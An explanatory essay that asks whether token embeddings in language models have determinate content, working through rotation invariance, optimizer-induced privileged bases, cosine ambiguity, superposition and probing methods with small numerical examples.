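# Do token embeddings in language models have determinate content?

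## What a token embedding is and what is in dispute

A token embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a language model stores for one item of its vocabulary. Language models compute with numbers, so each piece of text enters the computation as its embedding. Training sets the numbers, and a person who reads them learns nothing about the word they belong to. Many introductions to the field nevertheless describe the list as the meaning of a word in numerical form, while some philosophers hold that it carries no meaning at all.

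### From text to a row of a table

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match whole words, because English dominates the training text. Tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In the textbook's example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words but 27 tokens, and even *Ist* ("is") becomes two tokens.

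A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the typical size at 50 to 200 thousand tokens. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that building the vocabulary is separate from training the vectors. Because the merges depend on frequency, some tokens are meaningful units, such as the ending *-er*, and others are fragments. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives "ee" and "ea" as likely examples of fragments in English. Anyone who thinks that each embedding holds a word's meaning therefore has to account for the fragments, which have no dictionary entry.

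Every token has an ID, which is its place in the vocabulary list. If *cat* is number 5847 and *dog* is number 8392, the gap between the two numbers tells nobody anything about cats or dogs. The model uses the ID only to pick out a row of the embedding table, a grid with one row per token. A vocabulary of three tokens with two numbers each is enough to show the step:

| ID | Token | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
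| 1 | cat | 0.9, 0.2 |
| 2 | dog | 0.8, 0.3 |
| 3 | Tuesday | −0.4, 0.7 |

Picking row 2 gives the embedding of *dog*, [0.8, 0.3]. The same result comes from a multiplication. Write *dog* as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else: [0, 1, 0]. Multiplying this by the table gives

- first number: 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.4) = 0.8
- second number: 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3

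The zeros cancel every row except the one wanted. In practice, software fetches that row directly, but the result is the same as multiplying, so the table is an ordinary layer of weights that training can adjust like any other.

It also shows that any resemblance between tokens has to come from the rows of the embedding table. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The dot product of any two different one-hot vectors is 0, so in that form *cat* is no closer to *dog* than to *Tuesday*. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) accordingly lists the lack of semantic information as a main drawback of one-hot vectors. With the rows of the toy table, the dot product of *cat* and *dog* is 0.78 and that of *cat* and *Tuesday* is −0.22. I chose the toy numbers to give this result, but in a real model training has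 to produce them.

### How training moves the rows

The rows start out random. Jurafsky and Martin explain what happens next with word2vec, an older and much simpler program that learns one vector per word. Suppose the training text contains "tablespoon of apricot jam". The program treats *jam* as a true neighbour of *apricot* and draws a few other words at random, say *matrix* and *Tolstoy*, as false ones. It takes the dot product of the vector for *apricot* with the vector for each candidate and converts it into a probability that the two words occur together, using the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Then it corrects its error. For the true neighbour the correction is

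new *apricot* = old *apricot* + η × (1 − σ(*jam* · *apricot*)) × *jam*

where η is a small step size. If *apricot* is [1, 0] and *jam* is [0, 1], their dot product is 0 and the estimated probability is 0.5. With η = 0.1 the vector for *apricot* becomes [1, 0.05], slightly nearer to *jam*. For *matrix* and *Tolstoy* the program subtracts, which pushes *apricot* away from them. (Word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, one for its role as target and one for its role as neighbour. The vector for *jam* in this step is its neighbour vector.)

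Over millions of training steps, words that appear in similar contexts receive similar adjustments, so their embeddings end up close together even though nobody has specified what the words mean.

A large language model learns its embedding table in a similar way, but on a harder task, predicting the next token. Training passes the prediction error back through every layer to the rows for the tokens in the text. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, notes that such a model learns the vectors and its other parameters simultaneously. The rows therefore come to suit the particular network that uses them.

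### Static, contextual and output vectors

A token embedding is static, so the model fetches the same row for *bank* whether the text concerns rivers or money. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer then adds something to the vector at each position, drawn partly from the surrounding tokens. The result is a contextual embedding, which belongs to a single occurrence of the token. Jurafsky and Martin use two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, "because it was too tired" and "because it was too wide". To handle these sentences properly, the model has to link *it* to the chicken in the first and to the road in the second. The token *it* starts from the same row in both sentences, so that row cannot provide the link.

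If a model's middle layers distinguish river banks from savings banks, that is evidence about contextual embeddings and the computation that produces them. It doesn't settle what the stored row for *bank* contains, which might be something common to both senses, a blend of the two, or only enough information for later layers to distinguish them.

Besides its embedding, each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, called the unembedding. The model takes the dot product of its final vector with each unembedding to get a score for each token, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Some models use the embedding table for the unembeddings too, which is called weight tying. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 tie their tables, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 keep separate ones. The 2025 draft of the textbook calls tying the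 more common choice. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that separate tables are more common in models with many billions of parameters, where tying saves a smaller share of the parameters. It gives the two tables' share as over 73.4% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and about 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) compares each token's embedding with its unembedding in several untied models, which keep separate input and output tables, and finds the two largely orthogonal, with a similarity near zero. The embedding is the starting point for processing a token that has occurred, while the unembedding helps to score a token that might come next. A tied table has to do both jobs with one vector, and the output job shapes that vector more. *Kronecker Embeddings* summarises the finding that tied tables are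 more like the output tables of comparable untied models than like their input tables. A tied vector may therefore encode when a token is likely to follow as much as what its presence contributes to a text.

### Coordinates, vectors and arrangements

People who call embeddings uninterpretable can mean a single coordinate, a whole vector, or the arrangement of all the vectors in the table.

Coordinates have the worst reputation. In older methods each one had a label. A vector of word counts for *cherry* might have the entry 442 under *pie*, meaning that the two words occurred near each other 442 times. The columns of a trained embedding table have no such labels, and Jurafsky and Martin write that its dimensions "don't have a clear interpretation". *A Novel Mathematical Framework for Objective Characterization of Ideas* (2024) likewise denies explicit meaning to individual values, but adds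 that certain dimensions might capture gender, tense or plurality. The two remarks fit together if "dimension" means a direction through the space, which mixes many columns, rather than one column. (Rotating the whole space changes every column and leaves all distances as they were.)

A whole vector is hard to interpret in a different way. Someone given only the row for *cat*, without the rest of the table or the model, cannot say what it represents. This is hard even with the model. *From Word Vectors to Multimodal Embeddings* (2024), a survey, reports that it remains difficult to understand what specific information embeddings encode. But this difficulty doesn't show that a vector's content is indeterminate, since a barcode identifies one product even though shoppers can't read it.

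The arrangement is often easy to read. In one set of vectors from GloVe, a program of word2vec's generation, the nearest neighbours of *frog* are *frogs*, *toad* and then several scientific names for frogs, with *lizard* a little further down. *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026) notes that *mother* lies near *father* and *March* near *February*, whereas a single feature often responds to several unrelated things. Its experiment on token embeddings scores individual features against the arrangement in an ordinary model, which it treats as the ground truth. So a researcher who calls embeddings uninterpretable and one who calls them highly interpretable can both be right, if the first is talking about columns and the second about neighbours.

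### Vehicle, content and information

A vector may not represent anything even if its nearest neighbours make sense to a human reader. Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, which is the thing that represents, from its content, which is what it represents. On a car's fuel gauge, the needle is the vehicle, and its content might be that the tank is half full. Anything with content in this sense can misrepresent, as the needle does if it sticks at half when the tank is empty.

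A representation has determinate content when the facts settle what it represents and rule out the alternatives. A fuel gauge's needle, for example, moves with the volume of fuel, the height of a float in the tank, and the distance the car can still travel. The needle's content is determinate if something, perhaps the purpose for which engineers built the gauge, makes volume the right answer and the others wrong. Otherwise it is indeterminate, though the driver will still find the gauge useful. Determinate content need not be precise, since a crude gauge could represent only that the tank is roughly half full.

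Shannon information is a weaker notion. One thing carries Shannon information about another if learning the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The relation is symmetric, so a wet pavement carries as much information about rain as rain does about the pavement. Shannon information also cannot be false. If a street-cleaning lorry wetted the pavement, a passer-by's inference that it rained is false, but the pavement has not misrepresented anything.

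### Four questions in one

With these terms, "does a token embedding have determinate content?" breaks up into four questions.

1. **Does the vector identify its token?** It does if no two rows of the table are the same, because anyone with the table can then find the matching row. In a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, this amounts to about 15.6 bits of Shannon information about which token occurred.
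2. **Does it make facts about the token's use or meaning accessible?** Suppose someone fits a simple rule to the vectors of some words that name animals and some that do not. The question is whether the rule also gives the right answer for *cat*, a word it has not met.
3. **Does it represent anything?** If so, there must be something about which the vector for *cat* could be wrong, as a stuck needle is wrong about the tank.
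4. **Is there one thing it represents?** The candidates for *cat* include the string of letters, the pattern of contexts in which the string occurs, the concept of a cat, and the animals themselves.

An embedding can identify its token without revealing anything else about it. If the embeddings were random numbers, each would still identify its token, because they would all differ, but a rule fitted to some of them would not work on new ones. Similarly, a cloakroom ticket stands for one particular coat without revealing its colour or size. Something can also carry information without representing anything, at least on most views. Wet pavement, for example, makes it easy to discover that it has rained, but most views deny that it represents rain. The question of whether an embedding has a single content arises only if it has content at all, and theories of representation disagree about what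 that requires.

Those inclined to think that embeddings have determinate content usually argue from how training works. Barolo writes that an embedding encodes "the semantic content of the token", and bases this on the distributional hypothesis, the idea from 1950s linguistics that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A reader who doesn't know the word *ongchoi*, but reads that it is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach and chard often are, can guess that it is a leafy green. Training uses the same kind of evidence to adjust the embeddings. Zimmerman and colleagues go further, arguing that language models receive only sequences of symbols, so whatever they learn must be something that patterns of occurrence can convey. But that argument concerns the whole model, and much of what it learns could be stored in the layers above the embedding table. Zimmerman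 and colleagues also grant that it is unclear in what sense such patterns convey meaning.

The case against determinate content starts from the claim, made in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, that a transformer's vectors encode information about sequences of token IDs "without encoding any information about what data the tokens encode". The same arithmetic would run on tokens that encoded amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. The claim is hard to dispute as a description of the IDs, but it needs more defence when applied to trained embeddings, because something beyond the IDs put *frog* next to *toad*. A defender can reply that a pattern among symbols, however rich, is not enough to make a vector about frogs. This reply would concede that facts about use are accessible but still deny that the vector represents anything.

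One could also accept that the vector represents something but doubt that it represents just one thing. The row for *bank* covers two unrelated meanings. Even for *cat*, the letters, their typical contexts and talk of the animal occur together in the training text, so it is hard to tell which of them the vector represents. Similarly, a car's fuel level, the height of the float in its tank and its remaining range all rise and fall together.

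## Why the numbers in an embedding have no meaning one by one

The columns of an embedding table are largely a matter of choice. Many different tables, each with suitably adjusted later weights, give exactly the same language model, and the row for *cat* contains different numbers in each. This difficulty goes beyond the columns' lack of labels, since an unlabeled column might still measure something that a researcher could discover.

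### One model, many tables

Take three tokens with two-number embeddings: *cat* (3, 1), *dog* (2, 2) and *tax* (−1, 3). Multiply each one, as a row vector, by the rotation matrix

R = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]]

where the inner brackets are the rows. For *cat*, the new first number is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 and the new second number is 3 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.6 = −1.8.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
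| cat | 3, 1 | 2.6, −1.8 |
| dog | 2, 2 | 2.8, −0.4 |
| tax | −1, 3 | 1.8, 2.6 |

The rotation changes every number but leaves the dot products the same. Before the rotation, the first column might have seemed to measure how animal-like a word is, since *cat* scores highest and *tax* is below zero. Afterward, *dog* scores highest and *tax* is well above zero. The dot product of *cat* and *dog* is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 before the rotation and 2.6 × 2.8 + (−1.8) × (−0.4) = 8 after it. For *cat* and *tax* it is 0 both times. The dot products stay the same because a rotation turns all the vectors through the same angle, which changes neither their lengths nor the angles between them.

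The effect of rotating the embeddings can be cancelled by rotating the next layer's weights in the same way. Suppose a unit in that layer has the weights (1, 2), so that *cat* produces 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. After the rotation, the weights are (2.2, 0.4) and *cat* produces 2.6 × 2.2 + (−1.8) × 0.4, which is again 5, so nothing after this unit has to change.

### When a transformer can absorb the rotation

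A transformer has dozens of layers, and the adjustment has to work in all of them. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that it can, and called the property computational invariance. Their theorem concerns the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its contribution. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The recipe is to

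- multiply the embedding table by Q;
- multiply every matrix that takes its input from the residual stream by the inverse of Q, which undoes the rotation on the way in;
- multiply every matrix that adds to the residual stream by Q, which restores the rotation on the way out;
- multiply the output table by the inverse of Q.

The complicated operations inside each layer then receive exactly the same inputs as before, so it doesn't matter how a rotation would affect them.

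Only the normalisation steps between the layers could make a rotation change the model's outputs. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by a measure of its length. A rotation doesn't change the length, so rotating before or after this division gives the same result. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which does depend on the choice of coordinates, but *QuaRot* (2024) notes that one can first move those scales into the neighbouring weight matrices. LayerNorm, an older step, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so LayerNorm does not commute with every rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by building the subtraction into the embedding table and the other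 matrices that add to the stream. This gives an RMSNorm model with the same outputs, which any rotation leaves unchanged.

The theorem also holds up on real hardware, which rounds numbers. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic applied random rotations to a trained model with 200 million parameters. The prediction error rose on average, but by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. Engineers now routinely use this freedom to rotate the vectors. SliceGPT rotates them so that the least important directions line up with single coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter LLAMA-2 while keeping 99% of its performance on the test tasks. *TopK-Guided* (2026), which speeds up models by skipping some of their arithmetic, also starts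 from a rotated copy of the model that gives exactly the same outputs.

So the 3 in the first place of the vector for *cat* has no meaning apart from the weights that multiply it. The whole vector could still have determinate content, just as a ship is in a definite place even though its longitude depends on where geographers put the zero meridian.

### How training favours some coordinates

The theorem concerns a finished model, but the usual training method does favour some coordinate systems over others. An optimiser is the rule that converts prediction errors into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Rotating the starting point therefore rotates the whole course of training. Adam, a very common optimiser for language models, instead divides each coordinate's step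 by an estimate of how large that coordinate's gradients usually are. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient. A gradient of (3, 1) gives a step in the direction (1, 1), apart from an overall minus sign. The rotated gradient is (2.6, −1.8), which gives (1, −1), whereas the rotated version of (1, 1) is (1.4, −0.2). Two models that begin as rotated copies of each other therefore stop being so after the first step.

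Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proved that any fixed nonlinear rule applied coordinate by coordinate has this effect. He also trained pairs of transformers that initially differed only by a rotation inside their attention heads, the parts that bring in information from other tokens. The pairs stayed matched under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam, and the weight products that should have been equal ended up differing by 56%. The same contrast appears in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, by Caples and Neuhaus (2024). If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and then reverses the rotation, stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

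Adam's preference probably explains why some coordinates in trained models take extreme values. Elhage and colleagues found between 20 and 60 such coordinates in a typical layer of their model. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a strong feature would spread over all of them, and each of 1,280 coordinates would get about 1/√1280 of it, or 3%. The extremes disappeared when they looked at the same vectors in a randomly rotated coordinate system. Their experiments ruled out LayerNorm and made rounding errors unlikely, which left Adam as the most likely remaining cause, though they did not claim proof. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) strengthened the case by showing that a variant of Adam that does its averaging in a rotated coordinate system nearly eliminated the extreme values.

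A model may depend on the information in its extreme coordinates without needing that information to be in any particular coordinate. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that deleting these coordinates makes a model significantly worse, and that their size correlates with how often a token occurs in the training text. But deleting a coordinate destroys the information in it, while a rotation only spreads that information across coordinates. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with a rotation built in between the layers and the residual stream, the stream had no extreme coordinates and the models performed just as well.

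The best measurement of how informative single coordinates are comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They took 12 language models and a set of targets, such as the units of another model or people's ratings of how pleasant a word is. For each target they picked the coordinate that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on new material. They repeated this after random rotations, which would make no difference if coordinates were wholly arbitrary. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 with rotated ones, a small gap that appeared in all 12 comparisons. The gap was close to zero before training and grew as training went on. For linguistic features and word ratings, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.05. A rotation chosen to make coordinates match the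 features gave much higher correlations, between 0.58 and 0.78, and a single such rotation served all 16 feature tasks.

De Varda and colleagues conclude that the coordinates are "partially canonical". A coordinate of a trained model is slightly more informative than a random direction in the same space, but much less informative than a well-chosen one. They did not test the embedding layer, so the result concerns contextual embeddings, and the columns of the embedding table may not have the same slight advantage.

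### What word2vec's training fixes

Since dot products survive a rotation, a natural reply is that an embedding's content lies in its relations to other embeddings, and that these relations are determinate even if the coordinates are not. Word2vec is a good place to test the reply, because its training objective is simple enough to solve. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that the objective is at its best when, for every word w and every neighbour c,

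**w** · **c** = PMI(w, c) − log k

Here **w** is the word's vector, **c** is the neighbour's vector, and k is the number of false neighbours that the program draws for each true one. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance.

Suppose a text yields a million pairs of a word and a neighbour. *Apricot* is the word in 1,000 of them, *jam* is the neighbour in 2,000, and the two occur together in 40. Chance alone would give 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 such pairs, so the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. With k = 5, the dot product should be 3.0 − log 5, or about 1.4. This is because *jam* appears in training 40 times as a true neighbour of *apricot* and about 5 × 2 = 10 times as a false one, so the best probability the program can assign is 40/50 = 0.8, and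 σ gives 0.8 when the dot product is about 1.4.

These target values form a grid with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. Word2vec never builds this grid, but training in effect searches for two narrow tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors, whose product reproduces it. This is called matrix factorisation. The formula holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every entry. With fewer, training can only approximate the grid, and errors on frequent pairs count more than errors on rare ones. When Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on English Wikipedia with k = 5, the objective missed its best possible value by 39.3% with 100 dimensions and by 7.1% with 1,000.

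This result ties the vectors to facts about word use, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the numbers are empty. But it fixes only the products between a word vector and a neighbour vector, not the dot product of two word vectors, such as those for *cat* and *dog*. When Levy and Goldberg factorised a version of the grid directly, the standard method gave each dimension a size, and they had to choose how to divide it between the word table and the neighbour table. Every choice gave the same product, but an even split did much better on semantic tests than assigning it all to the word table. They had no theoretical explanation for the difference.

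### Similarities that depend on a stretch

The same freedom can change which words count as similar. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. *Cat* (3, 1) and *tax* (−1, 3) have a cosine of 0. Let the neighbour *fur* have the vector (2, 1). Its dot product is 7 with *cat* and 1 with *tax*.

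We can now double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the second (multiplying by diag(2, 0.5)), and do the reverse to the neighbour vectors. *Cat* becomes (6, 0.5), *tax* becomes (−2, 1.5) and *fur* becomes (1, 2). The products with *fur* are still 7 and 1, and the products with every other neighbour are also unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. But the cosine of *cat* and *tax* is now −11.25 / (6.02 × 2.5), or about −0.75. Using diag(0.5, 2) instead makes it +0.75. The same predictions are therefore compatible with *cat* and *tax* being similar, unrelated or nearly opposite.

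Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked this out for recommender systems, where the two tables hold users and items instead of words and neighbours. Whether the stretch is free depends on regularisation, the penalty that training puts on large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product of the two tables, any stretch gives an equally good solution. In a special case with as many dimensions as items, one such stretch makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. If the penalty applies to each table separately, as in weight decay, only rotations remain free and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether even these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse.

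Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective. If every embedding must have length 1, the embeddings can't be stretched, because that would change their lengths, and the cosines become unique again. That is right, but most language models don't put this constraint on their embedding tables.

Training can also settle what the objective leaves open. Singh mentions that, in factorised models, gradient descent in very small steps is known to preserve the difference UᵀU − VᵀV, where U and V are the two tables. If both tables start near zero, the difference stays near zero, which excludes solutions in which one table is stretched and the other compressed. That may be why word2vec's neighbours look so sensible in practice. The cosines would then have definite values because of how training began and proceeded, though the model could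 predict equally well with other values.

In a transformer, normalisation removes most of this freedom. The vectors for *cat* and *tax* both have length 3.16, but the stretch by diag(2, 0.5) changes their lengths to 6.02 and 2.5. RMSNorm divides by these new lengths, so when the next matrix reverses the stretch, *cat* comes out too short and *tax* too long. No single change to the later weights can correct both. *DOTResize* (2025) states the general point that rotations pass through RMSNorm, while other invertible changes need extra matrices to carry part of the transformation around it.

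LayerNorm subtracts the average coordinate, so adding the same number to every coordinate of a row doesn't affect the model, provided the output table is separate. Adding 10 to each coordinate of *cat* and *tax* raises their cosine from 0 to 0.97.

| Model | What one can change without affecting outputs | What survives between token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec's objective | rotations and stretches, reversed in the neighbour vectors | straight lines and parallelograms, but not cosines |
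| Factorised model with a penalty on each table | rotations | dot products and cosines |
| Transformer with RMSNorm | rotations, and one common scale for the whole residual stream | cosines |
| Transformer with LayerNorm and a separate output table | the same, plus a constant added to any row | cosines, once each row's average is subtracted |

The reply about relations is therefore right for the usual kinds of transformer and wrong for word2vec's objective, at least if the relations are cosines. Some structure survives even a stretch. If the step from *cat* to *cats* equals the step from *dog* to *dogs*, the two steps remain equal, and if a flat boundary separates animals from other words before the stretch, another flat boundary separates them just as well after it. In every case, the products between an embedding and the weights that act on it also stay the same. But relations of any kind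 may not determine that a vector stands for cats, since one can sometimes reassign what the vectors stand for and keep the whole pattern.

### More features than dimensions

Arbitrary axes are one obstacle to interpreting the numbers individually, and researchers can look for better axes. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) found some using independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding directions that vary independently of each other. On the new axes, most entries of an embedding are close to zero, and many axes are interpretable. The cosine of two transformed embeddings is a sum with one term per axis, so a researcher can say in which respects two words are alike.

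A space with 1,280 dimensions has room for only 1,280 directions at right angles to one another, and a model may need to represent many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do so by giving features directions that are only nearly at right angles. Many such directions fit, because two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of only about 0.03, positive or negative.

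Three features can share two dimensions. Let *animal* be the direction (1, 0), *plural* (−0.5, 0.87) and *formal* (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. If the token *cats* has the features *animal* and *plural*, its embedding is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so a later layer that ignores negative values can recover *animal* and *plural* at half strength, without *formal*. This works only if few features are present at once, because all three together add up to (0, 0). Each coordinate also responds to more than one feature, and rotating the axes cannot change this, because two dimensions do not have enough axes to give each of the three features its own.

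*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the journal-style version of a study that Anthropic first published in 2024, traces the idea to early work on embeddings. It adds that later experiments with toy networks showed that superposition occurs in at least some situations. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that the best arrangements in small networks form regular figures, such as the triangle.

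The evidence is less direct for large language models. The Anthropic study extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, and *Representational Capacity* counts this as direct empirical evidence of superposition. But the number of features depends partly on the researchers' choices. The extraction method, a sparse autoencoder, is a small network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and the researchers choose the dictionary's size. De Varda and colleagues mention work that found the days of the week arranged on a circle. A large dictionary could cover such a circle with dozens of separate directions, though the circle takes up only two dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that some extracted features influence what a model does, but still calls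 superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

The small overlaps between features can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) objects that researchers have mostly treated them as a random side effect of packing features together, and have rarely looked for patterns in them. If features overlap because they are related in meaning, the overlaps carry information about those relations.

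Superposition raises a problem about determinacy that rotation does not. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so the vector (0.5, 0.87) equals both *animal* + *plural* and 2 × *animal* + 2 × *plural* + *formal*. The vector doesn't determine which combination of features it represents, even when we know the axes and all the numbers. A sparse autoencoder selects the simpler combination because its designers built in a preference for few features. Whether that combination also correctly describes the model depends on how the model's later layers use the vector.

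## What can be decoded from a token's vector, and what decoding proves

A rule that combines all the numbers in a token's vector can often recover facts about the token, even though no single number has a meaning of its own. Researchers find such rules by training a small model, called a probe, to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vector. Much of the evidence that embeddings encode meaning comes from successful probes, but a probe could succeed for other reasons. The simplest possibility is that the vector only identifies the word.

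### Why a random table carries as much information

Let W be a token, e(W) its embedding, T any property of the token and I(T; W) the Shannon information that W carries about T. Processing something cannot add to the information it carries about T, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. If all the rows of the table differ, then

- I(T; e(W)) ≤ I(T; W), because a lookup turns W into e(W);
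- I(T; W) ≤ I(T; e(W)), because finding the matching row turns e(W) back into W.

The two amounts are therefore equal. The derivation doesn't depend on training, so a table of distinct random vectors carries as much Shannon information about parts of speech, animals or anything else as a trained table does. Training could only reduce the amount, by making two rows identical, so the amount of information in a vector cannot show that training gave it any content.

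In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) extended this argument to contextual embeddings. They showed that the vectors of BERT, an early transformer, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. They concluded that a perfect probe would tell us only about language, not about the vectors.

The choice of vectors matters for real probes because they learn from limited examples. Pimentel and colleagues measured how uncertain a probe remained about a word's part of speech after receiving its vector. In English, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with trained static vectors from fastText, but only to 0.64 with one-hot vectors. In Tamil, with about 6,000 words to train the probe on, 0.47 bits remained with fastText and 1.57 with one-hot vectors. A perfect probe would do equally well with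 both, since both identify the word. Real probes probably do better with fastText because its training places words the probe hasn't seen near words it has seen with the same part of speech, which one-hot vectors cannot do.

### Information for a limited reader

What training changes, then, is how easily a reader can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this idea a definition. Their motivating case is an encrypted message, which carries a great deal of Shannon information about an enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of rules that the reader may use. Each rule f takes an input x and assigns a probability to every possible value y of the property. Its penalty is −log of the probability that it gave to the true value. Then

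H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average penalty that any rule in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without access to x. The second quantity is the usable information, or V-information. (V must include rules that ignore x, which ensures that usable information is never negative.)

Take four equally likely tokens and two tables that store one number for each.

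| Token | Animal? | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | yes | 1 | 1 |
| dog | yes | 2 | 3 |
| tax | no | 3 | 2 |
| Tuesday | no | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the reader can only cut the number line at one point and assign a probability of "animal" to each side. Without the embedding, the best probability is ½, with an average penalty of 1 bit. In table A, a cut at 2.5 removes all the uncertainty, so the usable information is 1 bit. In table B, one of the best cuts is at 1.5, which separates *cat* from the other three tokens. The reader then assigns "animal" a probability of 1 for *cat* and ⅓ for the others, with an average penalty of (0 + 1.58 + 0.58 + 0.58) / 4, or about 0.69 bits. The usable information is therefore about 0.31 bits, although the Shannon information is 1 bit in both tables.

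If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as Shannon information. If V contains linear rules with normally distributed errors of fixed size, usable information amounts to R², the share of the variation that the rule explains, multiplied by the total variation. Unlike Shannon information, usable information can grow through computation, such as decrypting a message or the training that rearranges table B into table A. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a vector adds to a baseline by comparing a probe that receives both with one that receives the baseline and a row of zeros in place of the vector. With a word's spelling as the baseline, this could show whether the word's vector reveals more about plurality than a final *-s* does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to datasets, measuring how much structure a learner with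 limited computing power can extract from them.

The usable information in a vector depends on which decoder is used to extract it. A researcher who reports that an embedding encodes a property has always chosen a decoder, and that choice can determine the result.

### Memorised labels and unseen words

Even a limited probe may succeed by memorising. If *dog* occurs in both the training and the test sentences, a probe that recognises its vector can repeat the label it learned. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label in place of its part of speech and training the same kind of probe again. Nothing about a word's use predicts its random label, so the probe has to memorise it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

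"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports tests of probes on contextual embeddings from ELMo, a network that predates BERT. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real part-of-speech labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This second probe's success on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe learned random labels almost as well. Accuracy alone barely distinguished trained from untrained networks. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a network whose contextual part was untrained, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network.

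Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to penalise it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem, which is that accuracy on the control task depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. That accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. A safer conclusion is that the real labels fit the arrangement of the vectors better than random labels do.

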